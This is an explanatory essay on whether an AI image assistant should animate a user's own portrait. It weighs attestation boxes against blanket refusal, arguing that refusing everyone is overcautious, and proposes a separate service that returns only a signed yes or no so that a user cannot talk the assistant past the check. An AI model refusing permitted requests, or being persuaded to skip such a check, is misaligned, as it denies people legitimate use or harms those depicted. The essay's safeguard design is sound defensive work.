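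Attestation stops very few determined liars, as Consumer Reports' voice-cloning test showed. If a tick box made one liar in ten give up, taking the user's word for a speaking video would cost $4.50 instead of $5, still far more than matching. The box is still worth including because it can make a careless user think about whether a friend has consented, and it gives the provider clear grounds to suspend someone who lied. But the provider shouldn't use it to pass all responsibility to the user. In the Grok case, regulators investigated the companies that supplied the tool, not just the people who typed the prompts.

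Refusing everybody protects Ruth from Dan but also denies her the use of her own face. In a poll for the British performers' union Equity, 86% of respondents said that people should give permission before anyone digitally replicates their voice or likeness, according to Biometric Update's *UK performers seek right to challenge unauthorized deepfakes of their likeness*. A blanket refusal leaves people no way to give that permission. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post about the launch of an OpenAI image generator, argues that people who write rules around the worst case easily overlook the good uses those rules prevent. Refusal makes most sense when the possible harm is very large or when no available check works, and a provider should reconsider it when either changes.

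A request can be harmful even when the match is perfect. Ruth could add a broken arm to her own photo for an insurance claim, or place herself at a restaurant to support a false alibi. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends that regulators track harm from synthetic images in medical records, financial authorisation and court evidence, among other areas. An abusive partner could also force her to pass the check. The provider should therefore keep its output limits and watermarks after a match. *LPM 1.0* (2026), a paper on a model that animates characters from pictures, recommends that services require verified authorisation and ask users to declare their purpose, with regular audits. A user can lie about their purpose as easily as they can falsely tick a box, but a verified account tells investigators whom to question.

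### How the assistant gets only a yes or no

If a provider does decide to match, the conversational model doesn't need to see the selfie, the template or the score. Google already separates the two jobs for avatars in its Vids editor. Users verify and manage the avatar in their Google Account, and the editor lets them select it, according to Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026). For an uploaded portrait, the process could work like this:

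1. The assistant asks a separate checking service whether the account holder may animate a particular file.
2. The service opens its own screen, where Ruth agrees to the check and records a selfie.
3. It compares her face with the portrait and returns a signed yes or no, valid only for her account, that file and that request.
4. The video generator verifies the signature before it starts.

Dan can't persuade the assistant to skip the check, because the generator won't run without a signed approval for that exact file. When the service doesn't approve a file, it shouldn't reveal to the assistant whether the faces differed, the photo was too dark or the user changed their mind. It can show Ruth a message on its own screen saying that she needs better light.

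The assistant also shouldn't treat a yes as approval of what Ruth wants the video to say. The same arrangement works without biometric data in the staff-directory example, since a service that compares files can also return a yes or no.

Using a separate service to check faces keeps them out of the chat history, but that service still has to handle them. TikTok uses an outside firm, Jumio, to verify people who enrol in its likeness detection. Biometric Update's *TikTok taps Jumio for biometric verification in AI likeness detection rollout* quotes TikTok's assurance that Jumio may use their information only for that purpose. TikTok also promises to delete the face data within 30 days after someone turns the tool off. A contract like this limits what the firm may do with the data, but it can't stop someone from stealing it. The provider has to choose a service that keeps little data and tell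 users who runs it.

### What to tell a user whom the assistant can't verify

Suppose Ruth's portrait is 15 years old and the service doesn't match it to her. The assistant shouldn't accuse her of lying, since many people a matcher rejects are honest. It also shouldn't claim it can't process faces if the real reason is a rule. It could write: "I couldn't confirm that this picture shows you, so I can't make it speak. This can happen with old or dark photos. You can try a different picture or ask for a person to review it. I can also retouch this one."

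This way, she learns what happened and what she can do next, and Dan gets no score he can use. If the product offers no check, the assistant should say so plainly, so she doesn't waste time trying better photos or cleverer wording. It should suggest a review only if someone will carry one out.

The assistant needs to be just as careful when it goes ahead on the user's word. If Ruth asks it to brighten her portrait, it can do so without replying "you look great here", which would suggest it had recognised her. If she asks whether it knows the picture is of her, it should answer that it doesn't and is relying on what she told it.
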